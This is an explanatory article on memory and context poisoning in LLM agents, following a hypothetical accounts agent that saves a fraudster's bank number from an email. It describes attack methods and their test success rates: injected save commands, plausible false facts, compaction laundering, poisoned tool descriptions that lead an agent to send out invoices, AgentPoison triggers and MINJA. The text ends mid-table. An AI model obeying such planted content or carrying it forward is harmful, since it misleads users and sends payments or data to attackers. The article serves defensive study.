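# Memory and context poisoning in LLM agents: how connector data corrupts memory, and how to detect and contain it

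## What is memory and context poisoning?

Memory and context poisoning is the corruption of what an AI agent reads or remembers, so that its answers and actions go wrong. Usually, an attacker puts false or hostile text in an email, document or web page that the agent will read during ordinary work. The harm may end with that task, or it may appear weeks later if the agent saved the text and relies on it in a conversation that looks normal.

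### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools to carry out a task. The model alone can only produce text, but tools let it search, send messages, file documents and make payments. A connector is the software link through which an agent reads or changes an outside system, such as a mailbox, a file store, a database or the web. Whatever the connector fetches joins the context, which is all the text the model receives at one moment, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a basic weakness that the model processes all of this as one flat sequence, with no structural line between instructions and data. A sentence from a stranger's email therefore arrives in the same form as one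 from the finance director.

A session is one continuous run of the agent for one user or task. Its context is lost when it ends, so developers who want an assistant to learn a user's habits add long-term memory, which consists of stored entries that outlast the session and enter the context of later ones. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) makes a similar distinction between session memory, which is the full history of queries and responses in one session, and longer-lived memory kept, for example, as files, but warns that the vocabulary is still unsettled. Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory by content into facts, such as a user's preferences; records of past tasks and their outcomes; and procedures, which are lists of steps that the agent loads and follows.

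A memory store soon holds more than anyone would want to give a model at once, so a step called retrieval selects entries for the context. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a design in which the software compares the user's new request with the stored entries and adds the *k* closest matches to the context before the model answers.

Many companies rent these systems from a provider, which stores the memory on its own servers. Each organisation using the shared service is called a tenant, and the provider should keep each tenant's data and users separate from those of other tenants.

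### A constructed example: the accounts agent

In this hypothetical example, a company rents an accounts agent that reads supplier email through a mail connector. On 2 March, a clerk asks the agent to go through the week's supplier mail and list anything that needs a reply. One message, apparently from the company's packaging supplier, gives details of a new bank account. The supplier has not changed its bank, and the message is from a fraudster. The agent includes the message in its list. Because its system prompt tells it to keep useful facts about suppliers, it also saves the new account number to long-term memory before the session ends.

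On 27 March a different clerk opens a new session and asks the agent to prepare the month's payments. The agent retrieves the stored account number and enters it in the payment. Unless somebody checks the number, the money goes to the fraudster. The second clerk has never seen the email, and it isn't in this session's context.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) includes a similar case in its slides. A poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment, the assistant assures a finance operator that the payment meets policy, and the operator approves the fraudulent payment.

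### Store, write function, retrieval function

Dash and colleagues define an agent's memory as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store. The write function W takes the context and produces an update to S. The retrieval function R takes a query and returns a possibly empty subset of the stored entries. An attacker or an accident can corrupt any of the three.

Corrupting S directly requires access to the store. An intruder or a dishonest employee could open it and change an account number, for example. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by the access they require. It places AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, near the high end, since the attacker must be able to add entries to the text that the agent searches. A failed boundary between tenants would also count as direct corruption, since it would put one customer's entries in another's store.

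W is the more worrying target, because an attacker can reach it by sending an email. The fraudster in the example influences the context W works from without accessing the store directly, and W then writes to the store as designed. Dash and colleagues report that there is typically no check between the model deciding to save something and the system saving it. Context can reach the store through several routes, called write channels, and some of them need no explicit request to remember anything. The survey concludes that the attack surface includes any context that can influence what the agent decides to store. For an agent with a mail connector, that includes the inbox.

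R goes wrong when it returns the wrong entries. An attacker can word a text to resemble requests that users often make. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes this for documents planted where an agent's tools will fetch them. R can also fail without an attacker, by returning an old entry and missing the newer one that corrects it. An agent's exposure to poisoned entries depends a good deal on how R runs. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, whereas HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is in the context whether or not it is relevant to the user's request.

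*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, puts the same cycle in a form that shows how text travels through time. Let Mₜ be the state of the memory after session *t*, τₜ the record of that session, xₜ the user's input and cₜ what retrieval supplies. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)  and  cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where U does the work of W and ρ the work of R. Moving the second equation on by one session and putting the first into it gives

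cₜ₊₁ = ρ(U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), xₜ₊₁).

The fraudulent email is part of τₜ. The next user's request, xₜ₊₁, is innocent and contains no trace of it. The email's content still reaches cₜ₊₁ by way of U, and it stays available to every later session until some later run of U deletes or overwrites it. (The scheme writes only at the end of a session and reads only before one, which is tidier than OpenClaw, where the agent can search in the middle of a task.)

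A poisoned memory may be worded differently from the input that produced it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the software that writes memories may summarise, filter or rephrase its input, and that an attack needs only the relevant meaning to survive. Somebody who searches the accounts agent's memory store for the wording of the fraudulent email could easily find nothing, even though the store contains the account number in a one-line note.

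### Four terms that overlap

Writers use several related terms, not always in the same sense. Indirect prompt injection is a technique in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content, and an agent reads and obeys them. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, adds that the text need not be visible to a human reader, as long as the model parses it. Context poisoning and memory poisoning are names for the damage. Context poisoning, in the narrow sense, corrupts what the model reads in the current session, while memory poisoning corrupts the long-term store, which harms later sessions.

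The technique can cause either kind of damage. MITRE's *Memory* lists direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to plant a memory, but a memory can also be planted without an injected instruction. The fraudulent email in the example contains a false statement of fact and no instructions to the agent, which saves the statement because it looks worth saving. Dash and colleagues call this a weak-signal attack and regard such text as indistinguishable in meaning from legitimate content. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the agent has very little to detect in it.

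MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the phrase more broadly than the sense above, covering both the long-term store and the conversation thread. Readers who see "context poisoning" in a security report should check which of the two it refers to.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier than memory poisoning. Sotiropoulos describes it as manipulation of the data used in pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (the conversion of text into numbers that lets software compare meanings). Poisoned data used in training alters the model itself and so affects everyone who uses it, whereas memory poisoning changes only the notes the model works from. The two may be becoming more similar in practice. Sotiropoulos observes that the industry increasingly adapts agents through memory, without retraining, which moves risks once confined to controlled training pipelines into systems already in use.

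### One write against repeated injection

The main practical difference between prompt injection and memory poisoning is how long the attacker's text has to remain present. Dash and colleagues note that prompt injection needs its text in the context every time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

An attacker does not always have to resend instructions for them to stay in the agent's context. MITRE's *Thread* describes instructions that keep working for the rest of a chat thread, which can span several sessions and, on some services, several users. Larger context windows let them last even longer. Starting a new thread removes these instructions, but not any saved in a poisoned memory store.

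One write is not enough by itself, either. In Dash and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has to cause a write, control what it contains, and then have a later session retrieve the entry and act on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a poisoned memory as dormant until a matching request arrives, and that request may never come. Researchers therefore measure the stages separately. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content gets into the store, and the activation rate is the share of those stored attacks that later change what the agent does. The chance that an attempt succeeds from end to end is the product of the two rates, so neither is enough alone. The survey gives the same warning about one of the studies it covers.

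Despite the extra steps, poisoning memory can do more for an attacker than hijacking a single session. Suppose that one hostile email in ten succeeds at either. An email aimed at the current session then corrupts 0.1 payment runs on average. An email aimed at writing a memory that the agent then relies on in half of its payment runs corrupts an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.6 runs over a year of monthly payments. If the odds of success at the first step are equal, poisoning memory corrupts more runs when the number of later relevant sessions, multiplied by the share in which the agent uses the entry, exceeds one. Twelve runs is too generous for a false bank account, because an unpaid supplier will telephone. A false entry that nobody outside the company would notice could last much longer.

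### What OWASP's ASI06 covers

The security profession's most visible name for the problem is ASI06, the sixth of ten risks in a list that OWASP released on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and gave the entry its final name, "Memory & Context Poisoning". They describe memory poisoning in one line, as having "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction", and cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as their example.

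Sotiropoulos, who chaired the list, explained the entry's scope in a slide deck a month later. He said it covers both the short-term context window and long-term stores, including summaries, cached state, outputs saved for a later step, and entries in the document collections that an agent searches before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Attackers put forged or misleading content into any of these, and the agent treats it as trusted in later tasks. An overview slide in the same deck, still marked as a release candidate and using the earlier name "Memory & Context Injection", describes the effects as spreading across both agents and sessions.

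OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of the entry, narrows the problem to persistence, in which an agent takes in untrusted input and carries it forward. The post also extends the places to check beyond memory files to local configuration files and hooks, which are scripts that a tool runs automatically at set points. It includes them because all of these can shape later sessions and users tend to think of them as conveniences.

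ASI06 therefore covers more than memory poisoning. It would apply to the accounts agent on 2 March, when the false number is only in the context, and again on 27 March, when the agent retrieves the number from the store. However, the descriptions of how the poisoning happens assume an attacker.

### The same entry without an attacker

A genuine but outdated message can cause the same error. In this version of the example, the message the agent reads on 2 March is two years old and came from the real supplier, which has since closed the account. A clerk replied in the old thread that week, the mail connector returned the whole thread, and the agent saved the account number as current. The stored entry matches the one the fraudster planted word for word, and on 27 March the agent enters the same wrong number.

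A detector of malice will correctly pass this entry, because there is no forged sender or hidden instruction, but the company still has a wrong number in its payment run. Outdated records are a common problem in any system that copies facts from elsewhere, so detecting malice is not enough. In both versions of the story, the stored number disagrees with the supplier's actual account. Comparing it with an independent record, such as a supplier file that the finance department maintains by hand, would expose the error in either case.

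A partial remedy is to attach the time, source and status to each saved item and retrieve the latest valid state, as slides on agent memory from Tsinghua University (2026) recommend. With the date of the email attached, the two-year-old number would look doubtful. But the fraudster's number would pass that test because it is the newest in the store, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that some memory systems delete older entries in favour of newer ones. Preferring the most recent entry therefore protects against outdated emails but helps the fraudster, unless the agent also considers who supplied the number.

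## How does content from a connector become a stored memory?

An agent should consider who provided a supplier's account number before relying on it. Usually it can't, because that information is lost between the inbox and the memory store. Dash and colleagues see no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. In the case of the fraudulent email of 2 March, almost every step removes some information about its origin.

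### From the inbox to the payment

The email's origin is clearest on the mail server, which holds the full sender address, the route the message took and the results of any checks on whether it really came from the supplier's domain. The connector then fetches the message through a tool the company has approved. Information about the origin is first lost here if the agent's software judges content by the tool that delivered it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) examines a memory system that gives each source a trust level and caps the influence of the least trusted sources. The cap blocked false content until the attacker routed it through a trusted tool. The content then inherited the tool's trust level, and the attack succeeded every time. Keeping the original low trust level attached to the content stopped the attack again, but the paper leaves a working version of that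 tracking to future work.

Software converts the message to text for the model, and the connector determines which parts are kept. If the result contains only a display name, a date and the body, it omits the outcome of the server's checks on the sender. If a thread arrives as one block of text, an old quoted message can be hard to tell from the new reply above it.

The text then enters the context alongside the system prompt, the clerk's request and the rest of the week's mail. The agent's software may mark the whole result as tool output, but that mark does not distinguish one supplier's email from another's. The model then applies its standing instruction to keep useful facts about suppliers, and selects the new account number as one to keep. The instruction's criterion is usefulness, so the model can do this without taking the sender's identity into account.

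An agent usually rewrites content when saving it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* lists four forms that an entry may take, depending on the agent's design: a summary, extracted facts, a useful sequence of steps, or the verbatim text. A verbatim copy would preserve the email's wording, but the accounts agent extracts a fact, so "a message in the supplier's name claims that its account has changed" becomes "the supplier's account is", followed by the number. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general failure, in which an outside observation is rewritten as user history, a preference or a confirmed procedure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that even when the claim itself is unchanged, later parts of the system may be unable to tell whether it is outside data, a user's preference, the model's own inference or an authorised policy.

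Rewriting can also remove the conditions on a statement. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the accounts agent. An attacker's PDF for new suppliers contains a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. An agent reads it on 30 May and stores the payment details without the expiry date. On 13 July, the agent sends a payment to an account that is no longer in use.

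Keeping some details in the entry is not enough if the agent ignores them. In a case study, Chen and colleagues planted a rule about sharing smart-home data in four memory systems. One system wrote it into a text file as Rule 6 of the standing rules, and another stored it in a database row with timestamps and a scope. The agent with the database cited the row but still followed the rule and sent out the data without asking the homeowner to confirm.

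When the second clerk asks for the month's payments on 27 March, retrieval puts the account number back into the context as something the agent remembers. The entry doesn't record where the number came from, and a label can also misstate its origin. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for HERMES, shows memory entries under a heading that describes them as the agent's "personal notes". Under that heading, a stranger's claim would appear to be the agent's own knowledge.

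The agent then enters the number in the payment, and the payment system may record only that an approved agent acted for an authorised clerk. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* treats this as a problem of authority. An email from a stranger could not authorise a payment, so a note derived from it should not either, however trustworthy it sounds. The agent can still decline to use what it retrieves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, more attacks failed at that point than at any other, though about half succeeded overall.

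### Four write channels

The accounts agent saved the number because of a standing policy, one of four write channels that Dash and colleagues identify. They distinguish the channels by the event that starts a write and by the write authority, their term for whatever determines the content of the write.

| Channel | What starts the write | Who or what decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text in the context tells the agent to remember something | The instruction, which the agent stores as given |
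| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming content may prompt the agent to consider a write | The model, by judging whether the content fits the policy |
| Compaction | The context reaches its limit, or the session ends | The compaction prompt and the model that writes the summary |
| Completed task to procedure | The agent notices a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a user's correction or a success | The model, by judging that the steps are reusable |

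Developers intend explicit instructions to save a memory to come from users, but an email that contains one can start the same write if the agent acts on it. Nous Research warns that some models, especially small ones, tell the user they have saved a fact without calling the memory tool. The agent's reply is therefore poor evidence of a write, and investigators have to check the memory store.

Under a standing policy, an agent saves memories without being asked. HERMES, for example, saves preferences, corrections, facts about its environment and records of completed work as it comes across them. It may also save entries in a background review after a turn. By default, the user does not have to approve any of these writes. If the user turns approval on, the software holds background writes for review.

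Compaction replaces a long history with a model-written summary so that the agent can continue once its context is full. Agents often save to long-term memory at the same time. Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important context to a file, according to its *Memory overview*. The agent may therefore save an email's content there even if the user never asked it to remember the email.

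In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) shows how a summary can attribute a stranger's words to the user. He examined nine coding agents, all of which store each message's role, such as user or tool, in a separate field. Before summarising, five of them flattened the conversation into one string and marked each speaker with a text label, without neutralising imitation labels in outside content. An attacker could therefore put a false user label in a web page, and the summariser would record the words after it as the user's instruction. This happened in 87–100% of trials with those five agents and in none with the four that kept roles in a separate field, although each agent had only 15 trials. A forged instruction in the first summary was nearly always still there, and still attributed to the user, after the fifth.

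Such a summary belongs to the current session, so this is context poisoning in the narrow sense. It becomes memory poisoning when the agent saves the summary, or an entry based on it, for later sessions.

The fourth channel turns a finished task into a skill, a set of steps that the agent can load when a similar task comes up. The way the task unfolds triggers the write, regardless of what the documents contain. If the accounts agent resolved an awkward invoice in six steps, it might save all six, including one it took because a supplier's document recommended it. A user who asks for a skill outright is using the explicit-instruction channel, because the request both triggers the write and determines what the agent should save.

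### Weaknesses in the model, the prompts and the software

Dash and colleagues say that nine weaknesses leave these channels exposed, two of them in the model. First, the model receives instructions and data as one sequence, so a command in an email can make it write to memory. Second, when several sources share a context, the model cannot reliably tell which one a statement came from, and it may give an outside claim as much weight as one from the user.

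Dabirsiaghi blames ordinary code, rather than the model, for losing the origin of text in the five agents that flatten conversations. The code destroys the distinction between sources before the model sees the text, so neither a better model nor a better prompt could restore it. His comparison supports this explanation for forged labels, and developers can repair the code. But the summariser can also make the mistake without a forged label. When he planted the same words without one, one arrangement that used another agent's prompt on flattened text still attributed them to the user in 28% of trials.

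Write policies, the prompts that tell an agent what to save, also tend to be vague. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined told the agent to save relevant or important information but did not say what to leave out, so almost any supplier's bank details would qualify. Compaction prompts typically do not require the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones, so the model chooses what to keep by apparent importance.

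The other five are in the surrounding software:

- The software typically saves an entry without checking it. Nous Research now describes a scan of new entries for patterns such as injected instructions and credential theft, but a plausible account number contains no such pattern.
- All sources share one context, so an email about packaging can influence what the agent saves from an unrelated task.
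- An outsider can help to trigger compaction. A document of the right length fills the context while the hostile text is still in it, which makes it more likely that the text enters the summary.
- The agent can write a new skill without any inspection of its content. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that this is the missing check on memory writes again, but they list it separately because a skill directs later actions, whereas a stored fact only informs them.
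- An agent that improves its own skills can strengthen a planted step. It treats each run without an error as confirmation and builds later revisions around the existing steps. A payment to a fraudster's account also runs without an error.

Dash and colleagues report that HERMES compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, and they suggest that hostile input easily reaches that threshold. Nous Research's documentation instead gives 2,200 characters as the size limit of a memory file that never compacts automatically. When a new entry would exceed the limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries before it tries again. The software may have changed since the study. As currently documented, a long email would not trigger compaction of this file, but a series of saved notes could push the agent into rewriting older ones, which could again lose the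 record of where they came from.

### Visible commands and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. A strong-signal attack contains raw text that a classifier could recognise, such as a command to save an entry. A weak-signal attack looks like an ordinary fact, policy or record of work. The last column of the table applies each class to the accounts agent.

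| Attack class | Signal | Write channel | What the supplier's mail might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Strong | Explicit instruction | A command to save new bank details |
| Conditional command insertion | Strong | Explicit instruction | A command that takes effect when the clerk next agrees to something |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Strong | Compaction | The same false number, repeated in several places so that it seems important |
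| Policy-conformant fact injection | Weak | Standing policy | A plain statement that the account has changed |
| False precedent insertion | Weak | Standing policy | An invented record of an earlier payment that succeeded with the new account |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Weak | Completed task to procedure | A guide to handling invoices that includes one harmful step |

The email of 2 March is a case of policy-conformant fact injection. Conditional command insertion would leave a more misleading log for an investigator. In that attack, the clerk answers an ordinary "yes" to a question from the agent, and the agent treats it as permission for a memory write that the clerk never had in mind. The session log would show the clerk agreeing just before the memory entry.

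The boundary between strong and weak signals is less firm than the table suggests. Dash and colleagues count repetition as a strong signal, but their method for generating test cases includes subtler versions, in which each repetition is worded differently and matches the style of the surrounding text. Because no single passage looks unusual, a filter that checks one passage at a time could miss the repetition, while comparing all the passages might reveal it.

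False precedents and planted procedures give the agent a method, while a false fact such as a wrong account number has to fit into a payment the agent already knows how to make. The agent may copy a harmful step from a false record of past work because the record presents that step as part of something that worked before.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Hostile text can arrive in the descriptions of a connector's tools as well as in its data. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools. Each MCP tool has a plain-language description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. Someone who can edit the description can therefore give the agent instructions without sending it an email or a document.

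In June 2026, Microsoft described how this could happen to an agent that helps financial analysts with supplier invoices. The agent's tools are the company's list of approved suppliers, a mail connector and an outside service that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service has approved the outside tool without a separate security review. A developer at the outside service then changes the tool's description, but not its name or its summary for users. The new description includes, among what look like formatting notes, an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

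Some configurations accept a new tool description without asking anyone to approve the tool again. An analyst later asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, sends them to the outside service with the question, and receives a believable answer. The analyst sees nothing wrong, and every action falls within the agent's permissions. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it presents the invoice case as a pattern and names no victim.

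As Microsoft describes it, this attack works through the context and writes nothing to memory. It corresponds to OWASP's categories for tool misuse and supply-chain weaknesses, and Microsoft does not list ASI06. It can still affect many sessions, because the altered description enters the context whenever the agent loads the tool. Restoring the old description ends the attack as long as the agent hasn't saved anything because of the altered one.

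The tool description affects the agent's memory if one of the four write channels runs while the description is influencing the agent. The description could contain an explicit command to save something. The outside service could return false bank details, which the agent would save under a standing policy. Or the agent could turn the completed invoice check into a skill that includes attaching thirty invoices. Microsoft reports none of these outcomes, but each would follow from the channels that Dash and colleagues describe. In all three cases, the poisoned entry could remain in memory after the company restored the description or removed the tool.

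### Memory loaded whole and memory fetched on request

HERMES's built-in memory consists of two small files, one for the agent's notes and one for facts about the user, which together typically hold 13 to 25 entries. The software copies both files in full into the system prompt and leaves that copy unchanged until the session ends.

Because the copy in the system prompt is fixed, an entry that HERMES saves mid-session doesn't appear there until the next session starts, and a conversation on a messaging service can continue as a single session for weeks. HERMES also has a search tool that returns the original messages from past sessions, so a fraudulent message in an old transcript could come back even if the agent never saved it as a memory.

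Dash and colleagues say that poisoned entries influenced OpenClaw less often because it searches memory only on request. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a less sharp difference between the agents. An April 2026 version of its *Memory Overview* already describes a long-term memory file that loads at the start of every direct-message session, along with the notes for that day and the day before. OpenClaw had to search only for material outside those files. The study also used a single model for both agents. Chen and colleagues tested three models with each agent's own memory system, and their attacks succeeded from end to end in about 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on HERMES. It is hard to conclude from these two products that fetching memory on request is safer in practice, although an entry that never enters the context cannot influence the model.

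OpenClaw now decides what to load partly by where the content came from. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the software labels indexed content as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and stores the labels in database columns that the model cannot alter by writing text. After a tool returns content that the tool declares to be from the network, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes before the user's next message as untrusted. Untrusted content remains searchable but does not enter the long-term file that loads automatically.

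The labels depend on tools declaring their results correctly. Reading a local file does not mark the agent's output as untrusted, so a supplier's attachment saved to disk could lose the record of its outside origin. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, handwritten notes and direct edits by the agent may have no record of the session they came from. OpenClaw's developers do not claim that checking origins prevents every poisoning attack.

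For the accounts agent, the loading method determines how the false number gets into the context on 27 March. If the whole memory loads at the start, the number is already there when the second clerk types the request. If the agent has to search its memory, the number is loaded only when the search matches the packaging supplier, which is quite likely in a payment run that includes that supplier. The loading method also affects how quickly a correction takes effect. OpenClaw refreshes its automatically loaded files during a session, but a HERMES session that began before somebody deleted the false number would keep it in the system prompt until the session ended.

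## How often do poisoning attacks succeed in tests?

Published success rates for memory poisoning range from zero to almost 100%, partly because researchers give the attacker different powers. In some tests the attacker can write to the memory store. In others the attacker is one of many users who share an agent's memory. In a third group the attacker can only send content that a connector will fetch. The fraudster who emailed the accounts agent was in this third position, so tests with hostile emails and documents most closely resemble an attack through a connector.

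The meaning of "attack success rate" also varies. It can be how often the agent stored the attacker's content, or how often the agent later acted on it.

### An attacker who can edit the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few entries to an agent's memory or document collection and inspect the embedding model that the agent uses to match requests with entries. Each planted entry pairs a request containing a short trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The attack works only if a later user's request contains the same phrase.

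Retrieval returns the entries whose embeddings lie closest to that of the request. The attack therefore searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region, where the planted entries are the nearest neighbours. It minimises

L_uni + λ·L_cpt,

where L_uni falls as triggered requests move away from ordinary ones, L_cpt falls as they move closer together, and λ sets the balance. Two constraints keep the trigger readable and the harmful action likely. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere, so the agent otherwise behaves normally.

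The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent, with planted entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. The paper's introduction reports that retrieval succeeded in 82% of cases and the whole attack in 63%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the 63%. The attacker writes entries directly to the store, so there is no injection rate to measure. A stranger who emails an accounts department cannot write to the store this way or put a trigger phrase into the clerk's next request.

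### An attacker who shares the agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's account on an agent with shared memory. The agent stores past requests together with its reasoning, and when a new request comes in, it retrieves similar ones as worked examples.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent follows the explanation in its reasoning, and the software stores the exchange. The attacker repeats this, shortening the explanation each time, and the stored examples keep the agent reasoning the same way. Eventually the store contains a normal-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. The attacker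 can also influence which records the agent keeps, because this design relies partly on user feedback and the attacker is the user.

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Injection succeeded 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack produced the intended false reasoning for 76.8% of victims' requests.

Those averages may not hold when the memory already contains genuine entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine entries, two of them about the victim. Attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agent ranked entries by how few single-character edits would turn them into the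 new request, so a genuine question about the same patient could easily rank above a poisoned one that mentioned two patients. Sending four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference.

The two models resisted in different ways. GPT-4o-mini's injection rate fell to 26.67%, although Sunil and colleagues seem to count planted entries that reached the context here, rather than those that reached the store. Llama's injection rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the genuine examples. The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. The protection came from genuine entries close to the poisoned ones, and an accounts agent with no history for a new supplier would have no such entries to retrieve.

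### An attacker who sends an email or invitation

*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests GhostWriter, an attack in which the attacker can only send emails and calendar invitations. The attack has 16 scenarios, such as a false notice that a colleague's email address has changed. The paper runs each scenario five times on every combination of five memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for a total of 1,600 runs for each style of message. Every memory already held five simulated working days of mail, meetings and calendar events.

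The average injection rate was about 98%, largely because these agents turn every incoming message into a memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before storing it, sometimes lost the attacker's meaning. An agent that chooses what to keep could have a much lower rate. The mailbox was also simulated, so the figure assumes the attacker's message gets past any spam filter.

The average activation rate was about 60%. If that is a share of all stored attacks, the end-to-end rate is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. But the study describes this stage as activation after retrieval, so the 60% could be a share of only the retrieved attacks. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek retrieved about 94% of stored attacks, which would reduce their end-to-end rate to roughly 55%. The rate would be lower still for Gemini and Llama, which retrieved fewer in some designs.

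In these tests the user always made the kind of request that the attacker had prepared for. The attacker prepared by rewriting the message until it resembled a group of likely requests, using the score

Score(p, T, E) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ)),

where p is the attack text, T is the group of requests qᵢ, and E converts text to embeddings. The score is the average similarity between the attack and those requests. The attacker's embedding model differed from the agents' model, so the method did not depend on inside knowledge.

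This preparation appears to matter a great deal. The study also tested a standard prompt-injection text that had not been adapted for later retrieval. Agents stored it about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it affected later sessions in only 0–16.7% of cases. Getting a text into memory may therefore achieve very little on its own.

ExpeL had the lowest GhostWriter activation rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past attempts and treats them as examples, which seems to give a false statement less authority. But it followed the ordinary prompt injection in 92% of cases, so its design was not safer in general.

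### Six attack classes on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure separately whether an agent stores an attacker's instruction and whether that instruction affects its later behaviour. It contains 3,240 attack cases across files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack, code and skills. After the agent finishes a task, a model acting as judge searches the memory store for the instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it finds one, the test starts a new session with a related request, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the stored instruction. The researchers checked a random sample of judgements by hand and report agreement with the judge.

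The paper's "attack success rate" is the injection rate, so its headline average of 50.46% doesn't measure later harm. Its "retrieval success rate" is the activation rate among stored attacks. The end-to-end columns below show the product of the two rates. For conditional commands on HERMES, for example, 76.00% × 92.76% = 70.5%.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: injection | Activation | End to end | HERMES: injection | Activation | End to end |
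|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
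| Harmful step in a skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Unweighted average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

On average, attacks succeeded end to end about eight times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw. HERMES still averages 44% without the skill attacks, which did not apply to OpenClaw, so they do not explain the gap. HERMES stored attacks about twice as often, which Dash and colleagues attribute mainly to a looser policy on what to save. It acted on stored attacks 3.7 times as often, so more of the gap arises after an attack is stored. In the versions they studied, HERMES loaded its memory into every session, while OpenClaw had to search its memory.

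The attack success rate against OpenClaw varies between benchmarks. It was 5% in MPBench, but in MemSecBench, the benchmark with the expiring payment procedure, about half of the attacks succeeded on each agent. MemSecBench used different attack cases and several models, whereas MPBench ran both agents only on GPT-OSS-120B. Either the model or the choice of cases could explain much of the difference between products.

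The email to the accounts agent belongs in the plausible-fact row, where OpenClaw's rate is lowest, at 0.5%. Even that rate may not offer much protection, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If attempts were independent, about 140 emails would give the attacker a 50% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would resemble one another, so an agent that ignored the first might well ignore the rest.

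For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench places the text in a labelled block beside the user's request, so its hostile emails do not pass through a real mail connector. It also tells the agent to treat that block as untrusted. An agent without that warning might store more of what it reads.

### One false entry, several fragments or a delayed instruction

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases that people had checked by hand. Each case has a clean run and a poisoned run with the same final request. The main measure is the share of poisoned runs in which the agent gives the attacker's intended response. The total includes runs in which the agent failed to store or retrieve the poisoned text.

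Without defences, the corruption rate ranged from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5 and averaged 62.55%. Models that were more accurate in the clean runs weren't consistently easier to corrupt. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 97.12%, and its high corruption rate may mean that a model that uses its memory well also readily uses false memories. But GPT-4o had above-average accuracy and the lowest corruption rate.

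The average rate varied more with the structure of the attack than with the model:

| Structure of the attack | Runs with the attacker's intended response |
|---|---|
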